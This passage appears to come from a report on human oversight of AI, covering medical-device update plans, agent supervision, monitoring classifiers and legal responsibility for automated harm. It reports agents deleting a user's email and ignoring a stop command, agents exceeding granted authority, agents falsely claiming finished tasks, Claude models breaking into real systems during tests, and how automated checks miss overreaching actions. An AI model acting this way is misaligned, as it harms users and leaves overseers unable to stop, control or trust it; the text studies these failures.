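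In an example from the FDA, an imaging system highlights possible cancers with the help of an imaging drug. The plan allows the manufacturer to speed up detection as long as accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version processes images 20% faster and is statistically as accurate as before, so the manufacturer can release it and document the change. The manufacturer has to apply again for a version that uses a different dose of the drug, because the plan didn't include that change. The plan also doesn't cover a planned change that fails its test criteria. In that case, the manufacturer must use the FDA's ordinary rules to determine whether it needs a new application.

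The FDA asks manufacturers to compare each planned change with the device as it was before any changes, because small declines can add up. If a plan instead compared each version with the last and let it detect up to two percentage points fewer bleeds, five updates could lower the detection rate by ten points even though every version had passed its test.

The plan must also state whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether they will go to every site or only some. Local updates can suit a hospital's own patients better. But two hospitals could then use tools with the same name that make different mistakes, and an incident at one would be a less reliable guide to the risk at the other.

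### The hospital's half of the work

The plan binds the manufacturer, whose test data may not include a particular hospital's scanners or patients. The FDA recommends that manufacturers use labelling to tell users what has changed and how the device now performs, but someone at the hospital has to read the labelling and decide what to do.

A cautious hospital would first run the new version alongside the old one without showing its flags to anyone. The two versions might disagree on 60 of 2,000 scans. Senior radiologists could then examine those 60 to compare the versions, although this would not reveal bleeds that both had missed. If the new version did better, the hospital could switch it on for day shifts, when more staff are around to catch problems, and extend it to nights a few weeks later. Air traffic organisations also often test a change in simulation for several weeks without an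 incident before they put it into use.

The hospital should also decide beforehand what would make it go back to the old version, such as a certain number of missed bleeds in the first month. People who have just introduced something new are not the best judges of whether it is failing. The hospital can only go back if the old version still exists, so the contract should require the vendor to keep it available for a while. Staff also need to know which version is running, since they may have begun to adjust their habits to the new one.

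### What organisations do in practice

Manufacturers use these plans, and Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised them in all three of its main routes to market. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The plan required the new version to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test sets. Before release, the developers also had to show that the update did no worse than the previous version in patient subgroups, because a good overall average can hide a decline in some of them.

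Other manufacturers avoid the problem by not updating their models. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, they often sell a fixed model in the EU because of the cost and paperwork of a fresh assessment. A fixed model is easier to approve but can't adjust when patients or scanners change, so the hospital has to do more of the work. The reform would introduce plans like the American ones, but these cover only changes that a manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and makers of innovative devices often can't foresee them.

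There is much less evidence about what hospitals do after they install a tool. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the untested sepsis model, which suggests that many skipped local testing. Gaube and colleagues used four written cases to show that their template can expose gaps, but they did not test whether it prevents harm. A useful field study would compare the number of missed bleeds in hospitals that silently test each update with the number in hospitals that accept updates without testing them.

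Generative AI will make the method even harder to apply. A plan works best when the manufacturer can name a change and a test that would show whether it went wrong, which is difficult for a model that writes free text. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use such models, including how to monitor them after release. It has received more than 500, and RAPS's *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory staff, describes the advice as varied and competing.

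## How can people supervise AI agents that take many steps on their own?

A hospital can compare two versions of a bleeding detector by running them on the same scans, but AI agents are harder to check because each step depends on earlier ones. Suppose an office agent takes 400 actions a day, such as answering an email, moving a meeting or forwarding a file. If its owner needs 30 seconds to check each action, the agent will have to wait whenever she is busy, and she will spend 200 minutes a day on approvals, which might be worse than handling the mail herself.

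A person supervising an agent that takes 400 actions a day could read a weekly summary, but by then the agent has already sent its emails. She could instead check a random sample of 20 actions each day, which takes ten minutes and works for some mistakes. If 40 of the 400 actions share a visible fault, she has a nearly 90% chance of seeing at least one of them. If the agent sends one confidential file to the wrong person, she has a 5% chance of seeing it, and she can't take the file back.

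### What happens when people approve each step

The best data come from coding agents, which write and run software. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, designed its agent Claude Code to ask permission before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. The worry is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

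Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated AI check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six that the AI check allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

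The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its product needs fewer interruptions. But many real users weaken the checks. As of June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

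Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people engage more with a few large decisions than with hundreds of small ones. The 39% figure doesn't measure how many errors users caught, though, because they may have rejected many of those plans as a matter of taste.

But people can engage with a decision without making it independently. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 experienced analysts worked with a coding agent to evaluate a policy. They made four choices of method and then recommended whether to keep the policy. For each decision, a coin flip that the analysts didn't know about determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. On the four choices of method, the analysts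 went with the agent's option 86% of the time.

Afterwards, 77% of them repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Both options were reasonable, so nobody made a mistake by agreeing with the agent. But the analyses depended heavily on a coin flip when they should have depended on the analysts' own reasons, which is a failure of tracking. The agent's lean had a smaller effect on the recommendation itself, and that effect could have been due to chance.

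### How supervision changes with experience

People who have used an agent for longer approve fewer steps in advance but interrupt more often. An Anthropic study from February 2026, summarised by jc-aiwiki, found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The interruption rate rose from 5% among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. In older terms, experienced users had moved from being "in the loop" (approving each action) to being "on the loop" (monitoring the agent and intervening when needed).

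Experienced users interrupt more during complex tasks, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, so they may be learning what needs their attention. But the study it reports on didn't measure whether they interrupted in time or missed other problems. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, cautions that Claude Code asks users to approve every action by default, so part of the change in users' behavior may just be people adjusting the settings to their preferences.

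Supervising an agent by interrupting it also requires a stop command that works. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that in February Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, let an agent called OpenClaw read her email. She told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval. It had followed this rule for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent seems to have lost the rule when it compressed the mail to fit its working memory. It began deleting messages and kept going after she told it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

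Users also mean different things by control. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compares two Reddit communities in their first active week, 30 January to 6 February. One discussed running OpenClaw, and the other discussed Moltbook, a social network where agents post and people mostly watch. Software sorted 698 discussion threads into three topics by the words they contained, and an analyst matched each topic to a theme such as human control or reliability.

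Human control accounted for 55% of the OpenClaw discussion and 20% of the Moltbook discussion. The difference between the two communities' mixes of themes was 0.42, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). OpenClaw users wanted permissions, limits on what the agent could run and ways to undo damage. On Moltbook, people were more concerned with whether to trust an agent's posts and who was responsible for them. The three topics are crude, however, and put 79% of the Moltbook discussion under reliability, which doesn't match these concerns well. The study covers what people wrote, not how they supervised their agents.

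### Writing the rules in advance

Baum and colleagues conclude that people should do more of the supervising before the agent acts. In what they call anticipatory oversight, a person writes an agenda for the agent, lets it work within that agenda, then inspects the results and revises the agenda. Sheridan had already described a supervisor who plans, teaches and learns as well as monitors. Anticipatory oversight shifts effort from monitoring towards the other three jobs, because constant monitoring would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

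An agenda covers the purposes of the work, the limits of the agent's authority, the values and commitments the agent should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to a person. This last part lets the person intervene while the agent is working, but only in cases the person chose beforehand.

Delegating to an AI agent is similar to delegating to a human assistant. But a human assistant learns a good deal from training and colleagues, and a manager can ask whether the assistant understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that neither of these works reliably with an AI agent, so its owner has to write down more of her distal reasons, such as her plans and values. She can base a first draft on her roles. For example, a research-group leader supervises students, belongs to an institution with confidentiality rules and has obligations to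 a funder.

No draft of the agenda will be complete, and most of its rules will have exceptions. For example, the leader may let the agent decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but not from one who turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. Baum and colleagues therefore want an agenda to give the reasons for its rules and mark the questions its author hasn't settled.

An agenda is useful only if something makes the agent follow it. Developers can train the agent to respond to the reasons in the agenda, or build limits into its software, such as controls on access to certain tools. The owner can also restrict it from outside, for example by giving it an email account that can't delete anything.

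### One cycle with the secretary agent

The research-group leader's correspondence agent, which declined too many student meetings, shows how the cycle works. The wording and numbers here are invented.

| Part of the agenda | First version | Added after one week |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Answer routine mail and protect research time | Protect time for supervising students |
| Limits of authority | May decline meetings and send files to fellow researchers | May not send unpublished manuscripts without approval |
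| Values and commitments | Earlier commitments usually come first | Short notice is not a reason to turn a student away |
| When to ask | Anything that involves the funder | Before declining the same student twice |

In the specification phase, she writes the first version. She could try it on last month's mail before letting the agent send anything.

In the action phase, the agent works for a week and receives 120 meeting requests, 40 of them from students. It declines 24 of the students' requests and 16 of the other 80. It has a sensible reason each time, usually that the slot is taken. It also sends an unpublished manuscript to six researchers who asked for it.

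In the inspection phase, she sorts the refusals by who asked and finds that the agent turned down 60% of students' requests and 20% of everyone else's. Each manuscript request also looked reasonable, but she wouldn't have agreed to send the work to six people. She has now found two commitments that she held but hadn't written down. She may also find questions she can't yet answer, such as what to do when a student needs urgent help on the day a report is due to the funder, and she can tell the agent to ask her about those.

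Suppose the agent refers eight decisions a day to her, each takes her two minutes, and the inspection takes half an hour. She spends 110 minutes in a five-day week, compared with 1,000 if she checked every action. Because she checks less, she discovers some mistakes late. She can apologise to the students and find them new times, but she can't recall the manuscript, so that limit should have been in the first version.

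### Four ways the cycle can fail

The leader's first agenda was a specification failure because it left out something her role required. She can fix this herself once she notices the omission.

In a failure of translation, the agenda is right but the software implements it incorrectly. For example, the software might identify students by their university email addresses and miss those who write from private accounts. It might also apply a revision to the agenda so slowly that the agent follows the old one for another week.

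A compliance failure occurs when an agent doesn't keep to the agenda it was given. SmarterArticles cites an October 2026 study from Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities in which 19.2% of test runs had agents exceeding the authority their users had granted. What happened to Yue's inbox is probably another example, although the agent may have lost her rule before breaking it. Either way, giving the agent an account without permission to delete would have protected her mail better than an instruction in its prompt.

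Finally, inspection fails if nobody reads the records, or if they leave out important details, such as which requests came from students. The agent's own account isn't enough. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which working agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the computer showed that they hadn't.

The leader can write a better agenda and read the records more carefully, but usually only the provider can fix translation and compliance. Baum and colleagues argue that she may owe the students an explanation even when she is not at fault, a view they call strict moral answerability. They also argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. They think organisations should postpone using a high-risk agent if it can't be made to follow an agenda that people can inspect and revise, and they doubt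 that current agents meet this standard.

Their account covers one person supervising one or more agents. It doesn't settle how several managers should share an agenda, or who should inspect a result that several people's agents negotiated among themselves. Supervising agents this way also takes time every week, which an employer has to provide.

### Using AI to check AI

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to check riskier actions before they run. This model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the person.

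The user no longer approves each command but still controls what the check enforces. By default, the check treats only the user's current code repository as trusted and blocks more than 20 kinds of action, such as mass deletion or sending data to outsiders. The user can add trusted services, prohibitions and exceptions.

Someone also has to choose how cautious the check should be. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions and 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. A fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Adding a slower second look reduced the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. For an agent that takes 400 harmless actions a day, the second look would reduce false alarms from 34 a day to one or two.

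In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the check let a dangerous action through, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. A user who says "clean up" may not mean that the agent can overwrite shared work. Detecting danger better wouldn't solve this, because the check lacks information about what the user wants. Users can help by stating limits explicitly, and Anthropic still advises them to review high-stakes changes themselves.

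Some field evidence favours the automated check. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. The figures also depend on the judgement of the AI model that graded the harm.

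AI can also search records after the event, on a scale that people can't match. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The AI agent it relied on to find the relevant transcripts missed some, and staff discovered the fourth incident in these while preparing material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models.

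Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. One person working full time would need about 38 years to read the 9.2 million transcripts at 30 seconds each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four again is mildly reassuring, because a search that missed half of all incidents would find all four only about one time in 16. But four incidents is a small sample, and all came from tests built by the same partner, so the search might be worse at finding other kinds. Supervisors can measure this by planting different kinds of known violation and counting how many the AI finds. They also need to check some of the records it leaves out, since the first search left out the missing transcripts before any model had read them.

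### When safety rests on what agents can't do

A developer that can't yet rely on its monitoring may still judge the danger to be low because its agents aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues both that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misbehaviour.

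METR reviewed Anthropic's low-risk judgement in October and found that it rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not fully inspect the company's monitoring.

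If agents are considered safe mainly because their abilities are limited, the case for their safety weakens with each more capable model, even if monitoring stays as good as before. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Developers therefore need to show that their monitoring works before they have to depend on it.

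### Do advance rules create an illusion of control?

Anticipatory oversight produces a lot of paperwork, including agendas, inspection records and lists of revisions. An organisation could produce all of it without changing anything the agent does, then cite it when someone complains. Green raises a similar objection to human review of government algorithms, that a person's presence makes a flawed system look acceptable.

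Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal can't rule this out, but reply that it makes the illusion easier to recognise. An agenda that gives reasons is easier to tell apart from box-ticking than a bare list of rules is. An inspection that looks for patterns across many actions differs visibly from one that only files records. The person in charge still has to answer for the outcome, even if she has completed every form.

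The reply helps only if someone checks what the agent does, and their source of information matters. If the secretary agent writes the weekly summary, the leader may adopt its explanations without noticing, as many of the analysts did. She would do better to count the refusals in the mail server's records and form a view before reading the agent's reasons. She can also test the agenda by changing one line. If she doubles the hours reserved for students and the agent still turns away 60% of their requests when slots are free, the agenda isn't controlling the agent.

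## Who is responsible when a supervised system causes harm?

Responsibility can mean several things. Suppose the bleeding detector misses a bleed, and the patient dies while the scan waits behind flagged ones. Causal responsibility is about what led to the death. The missed flag, the thicker slices and the reordered queue all contributed. Moral responsibility applies only to those whom others can fairly blame, or at least ask for an explanation. Legal responsibility determines who must pay compensation or face punishment, and a company sometimes has to pay even when nobody there did anything wrong. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty that exists before any harm, such as the safety officer's duty to watch the error rates.

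If an AI tool contributes to a patient's death, a head of radiology who started last week may have a duty to fix the tool without deserving any blame for the death. Arguments about responsibility for AI often go wrong because one side means blame and the other means compensation.

### Matthias's argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from ordinary machines. The manufacturer tells the operator what the machine will do, and an operator who then uses it accepts responsibility for the results. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, its owner answers for the fire. If the candle explodes, its maker does. Machines that learn upset this arrangement, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

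1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between courses of action.
2. The programmers of a learning machine lose much of this control. They don't write its behaviour line by line, and they can't read what a neural network has learned.
3. The place where the machine works increasingly shapes what it does.
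4. A machine that adapts has to learn while in use, partly by trial and error. Some mistakes are therefore part of how it works.
5. Operators often can't supervise it, because it has information they lack, acts too fast, or does a job for which a human expert would be too expensive.
6. Society won't give such machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

Some harms will therefore occur that nobody had enough control over, and blaming anyone for them would be unjust. Matthias imagines a lift system that keeps adjusting to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay, and the building's manager didn't cause it.

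The fifth step treats two different situations as the same. Nobody can supervise a machine that acts too fast for anyone to follow. But if a machine has no supervisor because its owner decided one would cost too much, whoever made that decision can answer for it. The fourth step doesn't apply to a "locked" medical tool, although its makers may still be unable to explain a particular error.

The argument also depends on what people need to control. The lift's maker can't foresee a particular delay, but may know that about two people a year will wait half an hour, and could program a limit on waiting times. Matthias replies that such a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to assign responsibility. This seems too quick, since we don't excuse a speeding driver for not knowing which pedestrian would step out. But the argument still holds for a narrower set of cases, in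 which the maker measured the risk, reduced it as far as anyone could reasonably ask, and warned the users, but harm happened anyway.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias described only one problem out of four:

- A culpability gap arises when someone suffers a wrong but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. For example, nobody individually could have predicted or prevented an avoidable crash.
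- A moral accountability gap arises when people can't explain their own decisions to each other, as when a doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from software.
- A public accountability gap arises when officials can't explain a decision to citizens. The official at the desk may once have had discretion over a benefit claim that now lies with programmers at a private contractor, whom no parliament can question.
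- An active responsibility gap arises before any harm, when people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it.

None of these requires learning software. Large bureaucracies already caused harm through many small contributions, which political scientists call the problem of many hands. AI adds contributors, and each has a better excuse because the system is opaque.

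The distinction is useful because a remedy for one gap can leave the others open. A court could order the vendor of a benefits system to pay a family that wrongly lost its income, but the family might still never learn why it lost the income. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the belief that new liability rules would be enough "legal solutionism".

### Is there a gap at all?

Some philosophers think society can accept a culpability gap. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges occasionally collapse even when everyone has taken reasonable care. People accept this if engineers have made the risk as low as is feasible, both for each person exposed and in total. On this view, the same standard should be enough for AI.

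Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that treating the matter as closed comes close to assuming the conclusion. Engineers have a settled idea of reasonable care for a bridge, but nobody has yet agreed on one for a system that behaves in ways its makers didn't expect and that several companies and its users all influence. The objection is strong, though it might weaken as standards for testing and updating AI mature.

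Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that AI creates too many responsible people, not too few. The argument relies on a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be appalling if he shrugged and told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the parents have a right to an answer from the driver, even one as short as "I did my best and failed."

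According to Kiener's account of strict moral answerability, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault. Strict liability in law also applies without fault, but it leads to punishment or compensation, whereas an answerable person owes an explanation. Blame may follow only if that explanation is inadequate.

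One objection comes from David Shoemaker, who thinks people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. The lorry driver had none, since he couldn't have seen the child in time. As Baum and colleagues explain, Kiener replies that the driver could respond earlier to the reasons against hitting a child, by checking his brakes and keeping his speed down.

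In another of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day, the software and the tyres together cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Carol and Dan both contributed and both had a duty to guard against crashes, so each is fully answerable, and Carol's answerability doesn't reduce Dan's. Testers, interface designers and regulators may be fully answerable too.

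Kiener admits that this creates a practical problem, because the victims can't question everyone and singling out a few would be arbitrary. Part of the solution may be to start with those who contributed most, who have a stronger duty to reply. Another part is for somebody to volunteer. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, an earlier paper by Kiener, asked whether people can take responsibility for AI-caused harm simply by declaring it. Critics reply that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. On Kiener's later view nobody has to, because the volunteer was already answerable. The declaration makes it fair for others to turn to that person first.

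Those who believe there is a responsibility gap could object that people want someone to blame, and that answers are a poor substitute. Kiener replies that if everyone involved gives a proper answer, it is unclear what blame would add. This reply is more convincing for the lorry driver than for a large company. A company can pay a spokesperson to express regret after every accident and change nothing, so answers are more useful when the people asking can check them.

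Baum and colleagues show how a check could work for an AI agent. If a research leader's agent keeps turning students away, she might justify the pattern by showing that the refusals were right, given her other duties. Or she might concede that they were wrong but offer an excuse, such as a gap in her instructions that she couldn't reasonably have noticed. If her records support neither, she may be to blame. If her instructions were sound and the software didn't follow them, the provider has to answer for it.

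### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people rarely question everyone who contributed to the harm. They often blame the nearest human instead. Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because taking the blame protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts focused on the operators' mistakes, though the designers had given them a misleading instrument.

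The person nearest the harm is the easiest to blame because she is usually on camera or in the log, and her mistake is simple to describe. A decision about alerts that a committee made two years earlier is harder to see and to explain. Longo expects the same to happen with drone swarms unless organisations specify in advance who is accountable for what. Operators who had a real chance to prevent the harm may be partly responsible and still take far more than their share of the blame.

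### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the car, was in the driver's seat.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the last seconds:

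| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | It switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It changes to "other" and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and starts a one-second pause before any emergency braking |
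| About 1 | Vasquez looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, an alert sounds and the car begins to slow gently |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The system had over five seconds of warning but never recognized that the pedestrian was crossing the road. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't use her steady movement to predict her path. It treated an object classified as "other" as stationary. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

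Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The system gave no alert when the pause began. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision by the time the pause ended, the car wouldn't brake hard to reduce the impact, and relied instead on the person in the driver's seat.

Vasquez could have taken over at any moment by braking or steering. The car was travelling at about 44 mph and was roughly 110 metres from Herzberg when the system first detected her. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, would have stopped in about 58 metres. To stop in time, a driver had to notice Herzberg at least about three seconds before the impact. Vasquez looked up when the car was less than 20 metres away.

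The operator told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's interface and had not been using either of her phones, according to KQED. Her job did include reporting events on a tablet. But the police concluded that she had been watching a television show, and the NTSB found that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash, and judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or reduce its force.

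The NTSB also listed Uber's failings as contributing causes. The company had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively, and done too little to keep them from becoming complacent. It had switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. It had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Other contributing factors included Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of such tests.

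After the crash, Uber made Volvo's safety features available during automated driving, had the system keep an object's history when it reclassified the object, and let the car brake hard even when it couldn't avoid a collision. Because Uber could make these changes afterwards, it is hard to argue that the crash was simply beyond the company's control.

### Who faced prosecution

The NTSB doesn't assign fault, and US law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor concluded that there was no basis for criminally charging Uber as a company. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez, the only person charged, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

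The outcome resembles a moral crumple zone, but not fully, because Vasquez had working controls and could probably have prevented the death by following her employer's instructions. Still, her lapse was predictable, and the NTSB called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Criminal law focuses on individual guilt, and it is much easier to prove that one employee looked at a phone than that a company's many small decisions amounted to a crime.

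The car failed the tracking condition because it didn't respond to a strong human reason to stop, a person in its way. Whether the tracing condition was met is less clear. The NTSB ruled out Vasquez's knowledge of the system as a factor, so she presumably understood her job. The engineers understood the braking rules. But Uber had built its safety case on an attentive operator without making sure it had one, so the people who relied on that safeguard didn't properly understand how likely it was to fail.

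Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) argue in *Meaningful human control* that responsibility shouldn't exceed authority, and that authority shouldn't exceed ability. Vasquez had complete authority over the car, but her ability is more debatable, because she had to be able to keep watching, alone, while the car drove itself round a familiar test route. A second person, or an alarm that detected when she looked away, would have improved that ability, and only Uber could provide either. Uber also had far more authority than she did over the whole arrangement, so by this rule it should have carried more of the responsibility.

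### Negligence, employers and products

Victims can usually seek compensation through several legal routes, which vary by country. In a negligence claim, they have to show that someone owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person, and thereby caused the harm. Herzberg's family could have made this claim against Vasquez for not watching the road, and against Uber for poor supervision. No court decided the matter, because Uber settled with her husband and daughter within two weeks.

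An employer must generally pay for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if the employer took care. This rule protects victims, since most employees couldn't afford the damages. But it applies only if an employee was negligent. If a hospital's software makes the mistake, there may be no negligent employee, in which case the patient has to show that the hospital chose, tested or used the tool carelessly.

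Organisations can't easily escape responsibility by treating software as a separate actor, though. Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard the case. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it ordered the airline to pay.

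Under product liability, victims don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that a defective product harmed them. This seems to suit AI in one respect, because it avoids the question of what any engineer could have foreseen. But people harmed by a complex system may find it hard to prove a defect, and older laws left it unclear whether software was a product.

### The EU's new product rules

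In 2024, the EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive that covers software and AI systems. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still applies to older ones.

Suppose a hospital buys a bleeding detector in 2027, and an update the next year makes it miss bleeds deep in the brain. A patient suffers brain damage and sues the manufacturer. Under the old rules, the manufacturer could argue that the product was sound when sold. Under the new rules, this defence fails if the defect came from an update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

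The directive also requires a court assessing whether a product is defective to consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour. For compensation, this closes much of the gap that Matthias described. The maker of a learning machine can't use its unpredictability as an excuse, because the maker chose to build an unpredictable machine.

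The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. But if her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Logs and version histories are therefore important evidence for both sides.

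If the hospital substantially modifies the detector outside the manufacturer's control, perhaps by retraining it on its own patients' data, the hospital can become liable as a manufacturer. Manufacturers also have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, unless national law removes that defence. For software, that time includes the period when the manufacturer still controlled the product, so a company that keeps updating a tool has to keep up with research on it.

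The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool therefore can't use it. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, after it failed to win enough support from member states and industry. The applicant still has to rely on national law and existing rules against discrimination, and may struggle to find out how the tool reached its score.

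### How one jury divided the fault

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

Autopilot required the driver to stay attentive, and McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold the system and let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

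In this case, the law divided responsibility into shares because there were damages to divide. That doesn't contradict Kiener, since a driver and a manufacturer can each owe the families a full explanation while paying different shares of the damages. The jury also avoided the two simplest accounts, that the driver was solely to blame or was just a victim of the design.

Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. The verdict doesn't bind other juries, and two in California had sided with Tesla in earlier Autopilot cases. But it shows that a warning to stay attentive won't necessarily protect a manufacturer that could have stopped drivers from using the system in the wrong place.

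## What human oversight does civilian law require?

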